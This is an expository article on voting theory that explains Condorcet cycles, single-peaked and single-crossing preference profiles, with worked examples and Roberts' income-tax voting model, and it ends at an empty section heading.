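# Single-crossing elections: when voters, rather than candidates, can be placed on a line

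## What can go wrong with majority voting, and how does single-peakedness prevent it?

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Much of it deals with majority rule, which works well between two options but can break down among three. Majority rule does not break down (ties aside) in a single-crossing election, where the voters can be lined up so that, for any two options, those who prefer one are on one side and those who prefer the other are on the other side. This condition grew out of work in the 1970s on voting over income taxes. It is easiest to understand alongside single-peakedness, an older and better-known condition that puts the options on a line instead of the voters.

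### Rankings, profiles and majorities

Alternatives are the options that voters rank, whether candidates, policies or tax rates. There are m alternatives and n voters. Each voter has a ranking, which is a strict order of all the alternatives from best to worst. We write "abc" for the ranking with a first, b second and c last. A profile is the list of all the voters' rankings in one election, so a ranking held by two voters appears twice.

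Majority rule compares alternatives two at a time. Alternative x beats y if more voters prefer x to y than y to x, and the two tie if the numbers are equal. These results together form the majority relation. An alternative that beats every other is the Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician who argued that a voting rule should elect such an alternative whenever there is one. There is at most one, since two Condorcet winners would have to beat each other. A weak Condorcet winner loses to no other alternative but may tie with some.

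### The cycle

Condorcet also found that there may be no winner at all. Take three voters with the rankings abc, bca and cab.

| Comparison | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | voters 1 and 3 | voter 2 | a beats b, 2 to 1 |
| b against c | voters 1 and 2 | voter 3 | b beats c, 2 to 1 |
| c against a | voters 2 and 3 | voter 1 | c beats a, 2 to 1 |

Every voter has a coherent ranking, yet the majority relation forms a Condorcet cycle. Whichever alternative the group picks, two of the three voters prefer some other one. The outcome then depends on the order of the votes. Suppose the group first votes on two alternatives and then votes between the winner and the third. If it starts with a and b, then a wins the first vote and loses to c. If it starts with b and c, the final winner is a, and if it starts with c and a, the final winner is b. The alternative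 held back for the second vote always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the outcome.

*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) cites several empirical studies suggesting that cycles are rare in real elections. Duncan Black, the Scottish economist who revived the subject in the 1940s, thought the lack of a majority winner "by no means exceptional" once preferences lose the structure he had assumed (1948 paper, quoted in Vlek, 2009, *Duncan Black*). The two views are compatible if real electorates tend to have some structure. A cycle also requires a fairly specific pattern of preferences. Three voters can form 216 profiles from the six possible rankings of three alternatives, and only 12 of those contain a cycle. These are the profile above, its mirror image (acb, cba, bac), and the profiles that assign either set of rankings to the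 voters in a different order.

### Two impossibility theorems

One might hope that a cleverer procedure than pairwise majority voting would avoid the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, published in 1950, proved that none does if the procedure has to meet a short list of demands. In the modern form set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), the demands are these:

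- The procedure accepts every possible profile.
- It always returns a collective ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If all voters prefer x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- The collective comparison of x and y depends only on how the voters compare x and y.
- No single voter's strict preferences prevail in every profile.

With three or more alternatives, no procedure meets all five requirements. Pairwise majority voting fails only the requirement that the result be a ranking, as the three-voter cycle shows.

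Voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by reporting a false ranking. A voting rule, which here picks one winner from each profile, is strategy-proof if no voter can ever do this. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite two years later proved a related theorem. If there are at least three alternatives, each wins in some profile, and chance plays no part, then the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

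Both theorems assume that voters may hold any rankings, which is sometimes too broad an assumption. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a group is dividing a pie and each member cares only about the size of their own slice, so a procedure doesn't need to handle members who prefer a smaller slice. Theorists call the set of permitted rankings, or of permitted profiles, a domain, and much of the field consists of looking for domains small enough to exclude the cycle but large enough to describe real disagreements.

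### Single-peaked preferences

Black found the most famous such domain in 1948. Arrow found it independently, and Igersheim (2025), in *Duncan Black and group decision-making*, reconstructs the long quarrel over priority that followed.

Black had in mind committees choosing a quantity, such as a school-leaving age. If the quantity is a tax rate, it would be odd for a politician whose favourite rate is 20% to put 70% second and 40% third, since we would expect their support to fall as the rate moves away from 20% in either direction. A profile is single-peaked if the alternatives can be ordered along a line, called an axis, so that every voter likes them less the further they lie to either side of that voter's favourite, called the voter's peak. Voters share the axis but can have different peaks.

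The condition restricts only how a voter ranks alternatives on the same side of the peak, so a voter who likes 20% best may prefer 40% to 10% or 10% to 40%. Only the order of the alternatives along the axis matters, not the distances between them.

Equivalently, preferences are single-peaked if, for any three alternatives, no voter ranks the one that lies between the other two on the axis last among the three. To see that single-peakedness implies this condition, let x, y and z stand in that order on the axis. If the voter's peak is y, then y is not last. If the peak is to the left of y, then y lies between the peak and z, so the voter prefers y to z. If the peak is to the right of y, the voter prefers y to x by the same reasoning. Conversely, suppose the condition holds, and let y lie between a voter's peak p and some alternative z. The voter ranks p first among the three and does not rank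 y last, so z is last and the voter prefers y to z, as single-peakedness requires.

In a single-peaked profile, no voter ranks an alternative below both of its neighbours on the axis, so only the two alternatives at the ends can come last. If the voters put three or more different alternatives last, the profile is therefore not single-peaked on any axis. The profile abc, bca, cab fails this test because c, a and b each come last for one voter. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, reaches the same conclusion from Black's theorem, which implies that majority voting cannot cycle on a single-peaked profile with three voters, whereas it does cycle on this one.

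With three alternatives, the test can both confirm and rule out single-peakedness, because an alternative that nobody ranks last can go in the middle of the axis. With four, it can only rule single-peakedness out. For example, the rankings adbc and cdba put only c and a last, so a and c would have to be the ends of any axis, with b and d between them. Both voters prefer d to b, so d must be next to a for the first voter, whose peak is a, and next to c for the second, whose peak is c. No axis satisfies both conditions, because b must also lie between a and c.

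The same observation about last places shows how many rankings single-peakedness excludes. On a given axis, a voter must rank one of the two ends last, one of the two ends of what remains next-to-last, and so on until one alternative is left for the top. With m alternatives, the voter has two choices at each of m − 1 steps, so the axis permits 2^(m−1) rankings. That is four of the six possible rankings for three alternatives, and 512 of more than 3.6 million for ten.

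### The median voter theorem

Black's main result is that if a profile is single-peaked and n is odd, the peak c of the middle voter is the Condorcet winner. The middle voter is number (n+1)/2 when voters are ordered by the position of their peaks along the axis. Voters who share a peak can go in any order.

If an alternative x lies to the left of c, the middle voter and all later voters have their peaks at c or further right. For each of them, c is either the peak itself or lies between x and the peak, so they all prefer c to x. There are (n+1)/2 of them, which is more than half. If x lies to the right of c, the middle voter and all earlier voters prefer c to x, and they are again more than half, so c beats every other alternative.

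The winner depends only on the voters' peaks, not on how they rank the other alternatives. A debate in the Roman Senate around 105 CE, described in McLean's *Precursors to Public Choice* (2019), illustrates the theorem. The senators had to decide whether to acquit, banish or execute the freedmen of Afranius Dexter, whose death had aroused suspicion. Those for acquittal were the largest group but not a majority, and their leader, Pliny the Younger, secured a three-way vote so that the largest group would win. The leader of those for execution then had his followers join the banishers, and banishment won. If the senators' preferences were single-peaked along the scale of severity, which McLean thinks is a reasonable assumption, banishment was also the Condorcet winner. Neither of the outer groups had a majority, so the median senator favored banishment. Pliny's letter records no rankings, so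 the preferences are an inference.

When preferences are single-peaked, choosing the median peak also removes the incentive to lie that Gibbard and Satterthwaite found for unrestricted preferences. A voter whose peak lies to the left of the median can't gain by misreporting it. Reporting a peak further left doesn't change the median, and reporting one to the right of the median either changes nothing or moves the outcome further right, away from what the voter wants. The rule is therefore strategy-proof, and it belongs to a family of strategy-proof rules for single-peaked voting that Hervé Moulin described in 1980.

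### Odd and even numbers of voters

A Condorcet winner identifies only the top candidate, but Arrow asked for a ranking of all the candidates. When the number of voters n is odd, single-peakedness guarantees that majority voting produces such a ranking too, again because it limits which candidates voters can rank last.

Suppose x beats y and y beats z, but x does not beat z. Then more than half the voters prefer x to y, more than half prefer y to z, and at least half prefer z to x. Any two of these groups share a voter, because their sizes add up to more than n. A voter in the first and second groups has the ranking xyz, one in the second and third has yzx, and one in the first and third has zxy. So each of the three alternatives is ranked last among the three by some voter. But no voter ranks the alternative in the middle of the axis last among the three. This contradiction shows that x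 beats z.

The argument holds for any number of voters. If n is odd, there are no ties, so the whole majority relation is transitive, meaning that x beats z whenever x beats y and y beats z. This gives a collective ranking. Pairwise majority voting then meets all of Arrow's conditions except that it must accept every profile, provided that the permitted profiles vary enough that no single voter is always on the winning side.

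If n is even, "beats" is still transitive, but ties may not be. Elkind and colleagues give the example of four voters with the rankings bac, bac, cba and cba, which are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c. Candidate a ties with c, and c ties with b, both by two votes to two. If ties were transitive, a would also tie with b, but all four voters prefer b to a.

With an even number of voters, there is still always at least one weak Condorcet winner. The weak Condorcet winners are the candidates on the axis from one middle voter's peak to the other's, including both peaks. With six voters whose peaks are a, a, b, d, d and e on the axis a, b, c, d, e, the two middle peaks are b and d, so b, c and d are all unbeaten, even though c is nobody's first choice. Black left such ties to the chair of the committee. Another remedy, also Moulin's, is to make the total odd by adding a "phantom" voter, a fixed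 ranking that belongs to nobody and is single-peaked on the same axis. In the four-voter example, a phantom with the ranking bac makes the majority relation bac, and one with cba makes it cba. Somebody has to choose the phantom, and that choice breaks the ties as a chair's casting vote would.

### Where the line of alternatives gives out

All this depends on one axis that suits every voter. Such an axis is plausible for a temperature or a tax rate, but much less so for candidates, who differ in several respects. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that Black's conclusion does not carry over to more than one dimension. They prove a weaker result there, that under certain conditions the mean voter's favourite is unbeatable if a challenger needs a 64% majority to replace it.

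Black's proof also puts the voters in a line, but it does so by sorting them by their peaks along the axis of alternatives. Voters might have a natural order of their own, such as from poor to rich, even when no order of the alternatives makes everyone's preferences single-peaked. What follows for majority rule if the voters, rather than the alternatives, fit on a line?

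## What does it mean for an election to be single-crossing?

A profile is single-crossing when the voters can be placed in a line along which their preference between any two alternatives switches at most once. For example, if the voter at the left end prefers a to b and the voter at the right end prefers b to a, there is a single point where voters stop preferring a and start preferring b. We would expect this pattern if the line runs from one outlook to another. Voters can always be ordered somehow, such as by height or surname, but the order is informative only if their rankings change along it in a regular way.

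### The definition

A profile is single-crossing in a given order of the voters if, for every pair of alternatives a and b, the voters who prefer a to b form an unbroken block in that order, and so do the voters who prefer b to a. If everyone agrees about the pair, one block is empty. Both blocks must be unbroken because if the voters who prefer a filled only the middle of the line, those who prefer b would be at both ends, and the preference would switch twice. The same order of voters must work for every pair, though the preference can switch at a different point for each.

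A profile is single-crossing if at least one order of its voters passes this test, and we call such an order a voter ordering. Elkind and colleagues define the condition in these two steps, first for a given order and then for the profile, as does more recent work such as *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026). Saying that a profile is single-crossing in order of income makes a claim about how preferences vary with income, which a single voter in the wrong place can refute. If no order is named, the claim is only about the rankings, because the order that proves it need not match anything else we know about the voters.

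Suppose five voters, in order, have the rankings abcd, abdc, adbc, dacb and dcba. From the first voter to the last, the relative order of each of the six pairs of alternatives switches exactly once.

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Where the pair switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, d | voter 1 | voters 2 to 5 | between voters 1 and 2 |
| b, d | voters 1 and 2 | voters 3 to 5 | between voters 2 and 3 |
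| a, d | voters 1 to 3 | voters 4 and 5 | between voters 3 and 4 |
| b, c | voters 1 to 3 | voters 4 and 5 | between voters 3 and 4 |
| a, b | voters 1 to 4 | voter 5 | between voters 4 and 5 |
| a, c | voters 1 to 4 | voter 5 | between voters 4 and 5 |

If voters 1 and 2 traded places, the profile would not be single-crossing in the new order, because the preference between c and d would switch after the first voter and switch back after the second. The profile itself would still count as single-crossing, since we could undo the trade. Reversing the whole line works, because voters who agree on a pair of alternatives still stand together. Only the original order and its reverse work for these five voters, and any single-crossing profile in which no two voters share a ranking likewise has just one order and its reverse. The profile is not single-peaked on any axis, since each of the four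 alternatives is ranked last by some voter.

### Paths that cross once

The name comes from a picture that shows the rankings as columns, side by side in the voter ordering, with a path for each alternative through the places where it appears.

| Place | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | a | a | a | d | d |
| 2nd | b | b | d | a | c |
| 3rd | c | d | b | c | b |
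| 4th | d | c | c | b | a |

The path of d climbs from the bottom to the top, the path of a falls from the top to the bottom, and they cross once, between voters 3 and 4. Two paths cross wherever neighbouring voters rank the two alternatives differently, so a profile is single-crossing in the given order exactly when every pair of paths crosses at most once.

An alternative's rank needn't rise or fall steadily from one end of the line of voters to the other. Alternative c, for example, drops to fourth place when d overtakes it, then climbs to second by overtaking b and a.

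### Other ways to state the condition

We can also compare every voter with voter 1. Voter 2 disagrees with voter 1 only about c and d. Voter 3 disagrees about that pair and about b and d. Voter 4 disagrees about those two pairs, about a and d, and about b and c. Voter 5 disagrees about all six pairs. Each voter after the first disagrees with voter 1 about every pair that the previous voter did, and about at least one more.

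This holds in general. If a profile is single-crossing in the given order and some voter disagrees with the first voter about a pair, every later voter does too, because a pair can switch only once. Conversely, if the set of disputed pairs never loses a pair from one voter to the next, then for each pair, the voters who agree with the first voter all come before those who disagree, so the pair switches at most once.

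*On the Number of Single-Peaked Narcissistic or Single-Crossing Narcissistic Preference Profiles* (Chen and Finnendahl, 2017) lists this form alongside the one with blocks. Its own definition concerns three voters at a time. If two voters rank a pair of candidates the same way, so does every voter between them. A block has a gap exactly when some voter breaks this rule, so this definition is equivalent to the one with blocks.

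The three-voter form shows in what sense the rankings lie on a line. *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single-Crossing Property* (Puppe and Slinko, 2015) uses a notion of betweenness that goes back to the mathematician John Kemeny. One ranking lies between two others if it agrees with them wherever they agree with each other. In a single-crossing profile, each voter's ranking lies between that of anyone to the left and that of anyone to the right. The swap distance between two rankings is the number of pairs on which they disagree, and a ranking lies between two others exactly when its distances to them add up to the distance between them. From voter 1 to voter 3 the distance is 2, from voter 3 to voter 5 it is 4, and from voter 1 to voter 5 it is 6.

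Some definitions also include an order of the alternatives, but this does not make the condition stronger. Saporiti (2009), in *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing*, requires an order of the rankings and an order of the alternatives such that, whenever a ranking puts the later of two alternatives above the earlier one, all rankings further along do the same. In the example, alphabetical order works for the alternatives, since every switch favours the later letter. In any single-crossing election, the first voter's ranking can serve as the order of the alternatives. A voter who puts the later of two alternatives higher then disagrees with the first voter about that pair, and we already know that all voters further along disagree too. Saporiti also lists closely related conditions, including hierarchical adherence, intermediateness and order restriction.

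### How many different rankings can occur

A single-crossing profile over m alternatives can have any number of voters, but it can contain at most m(m−1)/2 + 1 different rankings.

This is because at least one pair of alternatives switches order each time the ranking changes from one voter to the next along the line. No pair switches twice, and there are m(m−1)/2 pairs, so the ranking changes at most m(m−1)/2 times and there are at most m(m−1)/2 + 1 different rankings. Saporiti gives a geometric version of the argument, which he credits to Hervé Moulin. Each pair cuts the line at one point, and m(m−1)/2 cuts leave at most m(m−1)/2 + 1 pieces. All the voters in one piece make every comparison the same way, so they have the same ranking.

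For four alternatives the bound is seven. The example has only five rankings because two of its steps each use up two pairs. We can separate those switches by inserting dabc between voters 3 and 4, and dcab between voters 4 and 5:

abcd, abdc, adbc, dabc, dacb, dcab, dcba

Now each step swaps one pair of adjacent alternatives, in the order cd, bd, ad, bc, ac, ab, and the list reaches the bound. First d moves from the bottom to the top one place at a time, then c moves up to second place, and finally b moves above a. The same pattern works for any number m of alternatives. The last one moves up m − 1 places, the next-to-last moves up m − 2, and so on, which makes m(m−1)/2 steps in all. Elkind and colleagues reach the bound with a mirror image of this construction, in which the top alternative moves down first, and get 11 rankings of five alternatives. For ten alternatives, the maximum is 46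 rankings.

We can extend every single-crossing profile to a list of this length. If two neighbours in the line have different rankings, then some two alternatives that are adjacent in the left voter's ranking are in the opposite order in the right voter's. Swapping them in the left voter's ranking gives a ranking that lies between the two neighbours or equals the right one, and repeating this fills the gap. We can lengthen the line at its end in a similar way. Unless the last ranking is the exact reverse of the first, it contains two adjacent alternatives that the first voter puts in the same order, and we can swap those next. *A characterization of the single-crossing domain*, by Bredereck, Chen and Woeginger, uses this to generate every single-crossing profile. We start from any ranking, keep swapping adjacent alternatives without ever undoing a swap, and place voters at any of the rankings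 this produces.

There is usually more than one way to fill a gap. Between adbc and dacb we could have inserted adcb instead of dabc, but not both. Compared with adbc, dabc switches only a and d, while adcb switches only b and c, so neither set of disagreements with the first voter contains the other. With three alternatives, two complete lists run from abc to cba. One is abc, acb, cab, cba and the other is abc, bac, bca, cba. Saporiti points out that these two lists together contain all six rankings.

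### Deleting voters or alternatives

A single-crossing profile stays single-crossing if we delete some of its voters, because the others keep their order and an unbroken block that loses members is still unbroken. It also stays single-crossing if we delete alternatives, because the voters still compare the remaining ones as they did before. If we delete b from the five-voter example, the rankings become acd, adc, adc, dac and dca. Voters 2 and 3 now have the same ranking, and each of the three remaining pairs of alternatives still switches once.

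A profile can lose an attractive property when a voter is deleted. Elkind and colleagues give the example of four voters with the rankings abc, abc, bca and cab. Here a is a weak Condorcet winner, since it beats b and ties with c. Deleting one of the abc voters leaves the Condorcet cycle, which has no weak Condorcet winner.

Closure under deletion also lets us show that a profile is not single-crossing by finding a small part of it that isn't. The cycle abc, bca, cab is such a part. The rankings abc and bca agree that b is better than c, but cab disagrees, so it can't stand between them. Similarly, abc can't be in the middle because bca and cab agree that c is better than a, and bca can't because abc and cab agree that a is better than b. One of the three must be in the middle, so no order works. Therefore, no three voters in a single-crossing profile of any size rank any three alternatives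 in this cyclic pattern.

### A restriction on rankings taken together

No single ranking can violate the single-crossing condition, whereas we can check single-peakedness one voter at a time once we fix an axis. A profile with one or two voters is always single-crossing, because the preference between any two candidates can switch at most once when there are only two voters.

Saporiti stresses that single-crossing does not limit the shape of an individual's preferences. If a, b and c are tax rates in increasing order, a voter whose preferences are single-peaked on that axis cannot rank b last. But the list abc, acb, cab, cba is single-crossing, and b is last in both acb and cab.

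What matters is which rankings occur together, and this has little to do with how far apart the voters are. The rankings abcd and dcba disagree about everything and form a single-crossing profile. Bredereck and colleagues give an example of three voters who disagree about very little and do not:

bacdef, abdcef, abcdfe

Each voter's ranking differs from alphabetical order by one swap, and each voter swaps a different pair. Whichever voter is placed in the middle has therefore swapped a pair on which the other two agree. The swap distance between any two of these rankings is 2, but if the voters could be placed on a line, one of the three distances would be the sum of the other two.

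Checking voters three at a time isn't enough either. Another of their examples has the rankings abcd, abdc, bacd and badc. Any three of these are single-crossing, but all four together are not. Because of the pair a, b, the first two voters in the line must be abcd and abdc, or bacd and badc. Because of the pair c, d, they must be abcd and bacd, or abdc and badc. No two voters meet both requirements.

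We can still fix the set of permitted rankings in advance by choosing a complete list, just as choosing an axis fixes the permitted rankings for single-peakedness. Any number of voters who take their rankings from that list form a single-crossing profile, because we can sort the voters by the list's order.

### Voters with ties

So far every voter has had a strict ranking, but many real ballots contain ties. We write a(bc)d for a voter who puts a first, d last, and b and c level between them. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2015), in *The Complexity of Recognizing Incomplete Single-Crossing Preferences*, study three ways to extend the definition, all of which reduce to the original one when nobody has ties:

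- A profile is weakly single-crossing if some order of the voters puts the supporters of a on one side, the supporters of b on the other and the voters who are indifferent in between, for every pair a, b.
- It is seemingly single-crossing if some order works for every pair once we ignore the voters who are indifferent between the two alternatives, wherever they stand.
- It is possibly single-crossing if we can break the ties so as to get a single-crossing profile of strict rankings.

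A weakly single-crossing profile is also seemingly single-crossing, because removing the indifferent voters from the middle leaves two blocks. The converse fails for three voters with the rankings a(bc)d, abdc and ad(bc). Only the first voter prefers c to d, and only the third prefers d to b, so these two voters must stand at the ends. The middle voter then prefers b to c while both neighbours are indifferent, so the profile is not weakly single-crossing. It is still seemingly single-crossing. It is also possibly single-crossing, since breaking both ties in favour of b gives abcd, abdc, adbc, the first three rankings of the five-voter example.

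The right version depends on what a tie means. If voters have strict rankings but report only part of them, the natural question is whether the full rankings could be single-crossing. If voters really are indifferent, the seemingly single-crossing version has the advantage that no pair of candidates visibly switches twice. The weak version treats indifference as a halfway stage between two opposite preferences. Saporiti describes this version for preferences with ties.

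For rankings with ties, the seemingly and possibly single-crossing profiles are the same. Every possibly single-crossing profile is seemingly single-crossing, since breaking ties leaves every strict preference in place. The converse is less obvious, because each voter's ties have to break in a way that leaves a consistent ranking. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023) give a short proof in *Recovering Single-Crossing Preferences From Approval Ballots*. The proof merges any two alternatives between which every voter is indifferent, and separates them at the end in the same order for all voters. For any other pair, an indifferent voter copies the nearest voter to the left who has a preference between the two or, if there is none, the nearest such voter to the right. The preference between each pair then switches at most once along the line of voters.

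We still have to check that no voter ends up with a cycle. Suppose a voter ends up preferring a to b, b to c and c to a. This voter looks for preferences to copy by starting from their own ballot, going left to the end of the line and then continuing on the right. Let Jo be the first voter on this route who has a preference about any of the three pairs, say for a over b. If Jo were indifferent between a and c, Jo would prefer c to b, and the voter would have copied that instead of b over c. If Jo were indifferent between b and c, Jo would prefer a to c, and the voter would have copied that instead of c over a. So Jo has a preference about all three pairs, and the voter copied all of them from Jo. This is impossible, because Jo's preferences come from a ranking and contain no cycle.

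The result covers approval ballots, on which voters mark the alternatives they find acceptable, because these ballots are rankings with two levels. A set of approval ballots could have come from voters with single-crossing rankings exactly when the voters can be put in one order such that, for every pair of alternatives a and b, all those who approve a but not b are on one side of all those who approve b but not a.

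The proof fails if voters may omit comparisons instead of declaring ties. The 2015 paper by Elkind and colleagues has an example with four voters in a fixed order. Voter 1 reports abc, voter 2 reports only that c is better than b, voter 3 only that b is better than a, and voter 4 only that a is better than c. No pair switches twice in the reported comparisons. But in any single-crossing completion in this order, voter 4 would have to agree with voter 2 that c is better than b and with voter 3 that b is better than a, and so prefer c to a, contrary to voter 4's report. Putting voter 4 ahead of voter 3 does allow a completion. Adding three more alternatives, which the voters rank in a way that forces the original order, rules out this reordering, and the resulting profile is seemingly but not possibly single-crossing.

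## Why would voters line up this way? Roberts' income-tax model and what followed

Single-crossing is a condition on how rankings change from one voter to the next, so any reason to expect it must come from a difference between voters. The first such difference economists identified was income. If a tax pays for a benefit that everyone shares equally, poorer voters contribute less to it, so we would expect them to favour higher rates than richer voters do. Proving this takes some care, because people may work less when taxes rise, and a voter can then prefer both a low rate and a high rate to one in between.

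### A vote on three tax rates

Consider a flat tax, under which everyone pays the same share t of their income and the government hands the revenue back as an equal grant to each voter. Voters differ only in their productivity w. A voter who earns y keeps (1 − t)y, receives the grant and bears an effort cost of y²/(2w²), which is lower for more productive people. The voter therefore chooses y to maximise

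(1 − t)y − y²/(2w²) + grant.

The best choice is y = (1 − t)w², so a 40% tax makes everyone earn 40% less than they would without it. Putting this income back into the formula gives the voter's utility at rate t:

(1 − t)²w²/2 + grant.

Suppose three voters have w² equal to 0.5, 1 and 4.5, and the possible tax rates are 0%, 20% and 40%. The average of w² is 2, so a tax at rate t raises 2t(1 − t) per head, which is 0.32 at 20% and 0.48 at 40%. Running either tax costs 0.2 per head, which leaves grants of 0.12 and 0.28. At 0% there is no cost and no grant.

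| Voter | Utility at 0% | Utility at 20% | Utility at 40% | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 40-20-0 |
| w² = 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0-40-20 |
| w² = 4.5 | 2.25 | 1.56 | 1.09 | 0-20-40 |

The profile is single-crossing when voters are ordered by productivity. Only the least productive voter prefers either tax to no tax, and only the most productive voter prefers 20% to 40%. But the profile is not single-peaked on any axis, because each rate is some voter's last choice. The middle voter would rather have no tax, but if the group is going to pay the fixed cost anyway, this voter wants a grant large enough to justify it.

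Without the fixed cost, the middle voter's utilities would be 0.50, 0.64 and 0.66, and the profile would be single-peaked. With this particular effort cost, every voter's utility would then have a single peak over the whole range of tax rates.

Other patterns of work can break single-peakedness without any fixed cost. In *Single-Crossing, Strategic Voting and the Median Choice Rule*, Saporiti and Tohmé describe a model in which voters differ in how much time they have for work. All voters take the same amount of leisure at a given tax rate and earn 1 per unit of time worked. Their preferences may not be single-peaked if working time falls steeply at low tax rates and then levels off.

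As an extreme case, suppose everyone works 0.2 units less once the rate passes 10%, and otherwise doesn't react to the tax. At a rate of 10%, workers are indifferent between working those 0.2 units and taking them as leisure, but the government loses the tax on them, which reduces each voter's grant by 0.02. A voter who has less time for work than average gains the tax rate times the shortfall from redistribution. With a shortfall of 0.1, the net gain is 0.015 − 0.02 = −0.005 from a 15% tax and 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02 from a 40% tax, so the voter's ranking is 40-0-15. A voter with a shortfall of 0.3 has the ranking 40-15-0, and one with 0.4 more time than average has 0-15-40. Each rate is again last for someone, and the profile is still single-crossing.

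### Roberts' condition

Thomas Romer (1975) found conditions under which preferences over tax rates are single-peaked even though people adjust how much they work. Roberts (1977), in *Voting over income tax schedules*, replaced single-peakedness with a weaker condition he called hierarchical adherence. Taxes may change how much people earn, but the ordering of voters by income must be the same under every tax schedule. In the first example, incomes are 0.5, 1 and 4.5 without a tax and 0.3, 0.6 and 2.7 with a 40% tax, so the order stays the same.

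The order of incomes matters because a voter's income determines how much a tax increase costs that voter. If the rate rises by one percentage point, someone who earns 300 pays 3 more and needs the grant to rise by 3 to be no worse off. Someone who earns 100 needs it to rise by only 1. Both may adjust their hours, but for a small increase this makes almost no difference to their utility, since they were already working the hours that suited them best.

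Suppose a richer voter strictly prefers a policy with a high rate and a large grant to one with a low rate and a small grant. We can start from the low-rate policy and raise the rate in small steps, each time raising the grant just enough to keep the richer voter indifferent. The poorer voter never earns more than the richer one at any step, so each increase in the grant compensates the poorer voter at least as well as the richer one. When the rate reaches the high-rate policy's level, the grant is still smaller than that policy's grant, because the richer voter strictly prefers the high-rate policy. The poorer voter must therefore prefer the high-rate policy too.

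So whenever a voter prefers the higher of two rates, everyone poorer does as well, as single-crossing in order of income requires. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2006), in *Fairness and Direct Democracy*, credit Joshua Gans and Michael Smart with showing that hierarchical adherence and single-crossing are equivalent in the context of redistribution. The equivalence does not extend to every ballot with a few fixed options, because two voters always form a single-crossing profile, even if a tax violates hierarchical adherence by reversing which of them earns more.

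The usual explanation for why the order of incomes is so stable comes from James Mirrlees. Elkind and colleagues and *Small One-Dimensional Euclidean Preference Profiles* (2018) both credit him, alongside Roberts, as a source of the single-crossing condition. In his 1971 model of income taxation, people differ in productivity, and a more productive person needs less effort to earn a given amount. In the first example, the extra effort needed to raise income from y₁ to y₂ is (y₂² − y₁²)/(2w²), which falls as w rises. If the extra income is worth the effort to one person, it is worth the effort to anyone more productive. The more productive person therefore earns at least as much under any tax schedule.

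Mirrlees looked for the tax that maximises social welfare, given that people choose how much to earn (Berliant and Boyer, 2022, *Politics and Income Taxes*). He was not studying elections, but Roberts used the same kind of order among workers to study what they would vote for.

### When one number describes each voter

The same argument works for policies other than taxes. Suppose a single number θ, the voter's type, determines how much utility a voter gets from each policy. If the difference in utility between two policies changes sign at most once as θ rises, then the voters who prefer one policy all have lower types than the voters who prefer the other. If this holds for every pair of policies, the profile is single-crossing when voters are ordered by type.

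The simplest case is a utility that is linear in the type. In the first example the type is w², and the utilities are:

- 0.5w² at a rate of 0%
- 0.12 + 0.32w² at 20%
- 0.28 + 0.18w² at 40%

Two different straight lines cross at most once. The lines for 0% and 20% cross at w² = 0.67, those for 0% and 40% at 0.875, and those for 20% and 40% at 1.14. As w² rises through these points, the ranking changes from 40-20-0 to 40-0-20, then to 0-40-20 and finally to 0-20-40. Four rankings are the most that a single-crossing profile of three alternatives can contain. Different grants would move the crossing points, but each pair of lines would still cross at most once.

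A more general condition is increasing differences, meaning that the advantage of one policy over another rises steadily with the type. Saporiti checks this for the model with different amounts of working time. If θ is the time a voter loses, the advantage of a higher rate t′ over a lower rate t″ grows by t′ − t″ for each unit of θ. Besides income and productivity, the type could be years of education or a discount factor, which measures how much the voter cares about the future. Increasing differences is stronger than necessary, since the advantage can rise and fall as long as it crosses zero only once.

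Only rankings matter, so we can also ignore any part of a voter's utility that is the same for all policies. Suppose voters and policies have positions on a left-right scale, and a voter at θ gets utility −(x − θ)² from a policy at x. This equals 2θx − x² − θ². The θ² term is the same for every policy, and the rest is linear in θ, so these voters are single-crossing from left to right. If a voter prefers the further right of two policies, so does every voter to their right.

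When policies combine two quantities, such as a tax rate and a grant, economists often state the single-crossing condition in terms of trade-offs. Under the Spence–Mirrlees condition, the rate at which a voter would exchange one quantity for the other rises with the voter's type. Saporiti notes that this is equivalent to single-crossing under some smoothness assumptions. Roberts' argument is an example, because the extra grant a voter demands in return for a higher tax rate is proportional to the voter's income.

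### From incomes to rankings

A year after Roberts, Grandmont (1978), in *Intermediate Preferences and the Majority Rule*, stated the idea without reference to taxes. Each voter has a characteristic, which can be a number or a point in a space with several dimensions. Preferences are intermediate if, whenever two voters rank two policies the same way, any voter whose characteristic lies between theirs ranks them that way too. When the characteristic is a single number, this is the three-voter form of single-crossing. With two characteristics, such as income and age, the boundary between the supporters of two policies is a line across a plane instead of a point on a line. These boundaries can run in different directions for different pairs of policies, so the voters need not form a single-crossing profile.

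Paul Rothstein's *Order restricted preferences and majority rule* (1990) introduced order restriction, a condition that does not refer to voters' characteristics. It requires only that some order of the voters works for every pair of alternatives. For strict rankings, it is the same as single-crossing in the sense of the previous section. A model that orders voters by income needs a stronger condition, because that particular order has to work.

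Saporiti (2003), in *Essays on Political Economy and Social Choice*, recounts that by the 1990s economists were using two kinds of condition. Some papers assumed that voters' trade-offs between two quantities rise or fall along an order of the voters. Others, including those of Roberts and Grandmont, ordered the preferences themselves. Gans and Smart (1996), in *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences*, showed that these conditions either imply or are equivalent to one general version of single-crossing, which uses only how voters rank the alternatives. This was useful in practice because a researcher with a new model can easily check the general condition by looking at the gap between two utilities, without having to prove a new theorem about majority rule.

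### Taxes that are not flat

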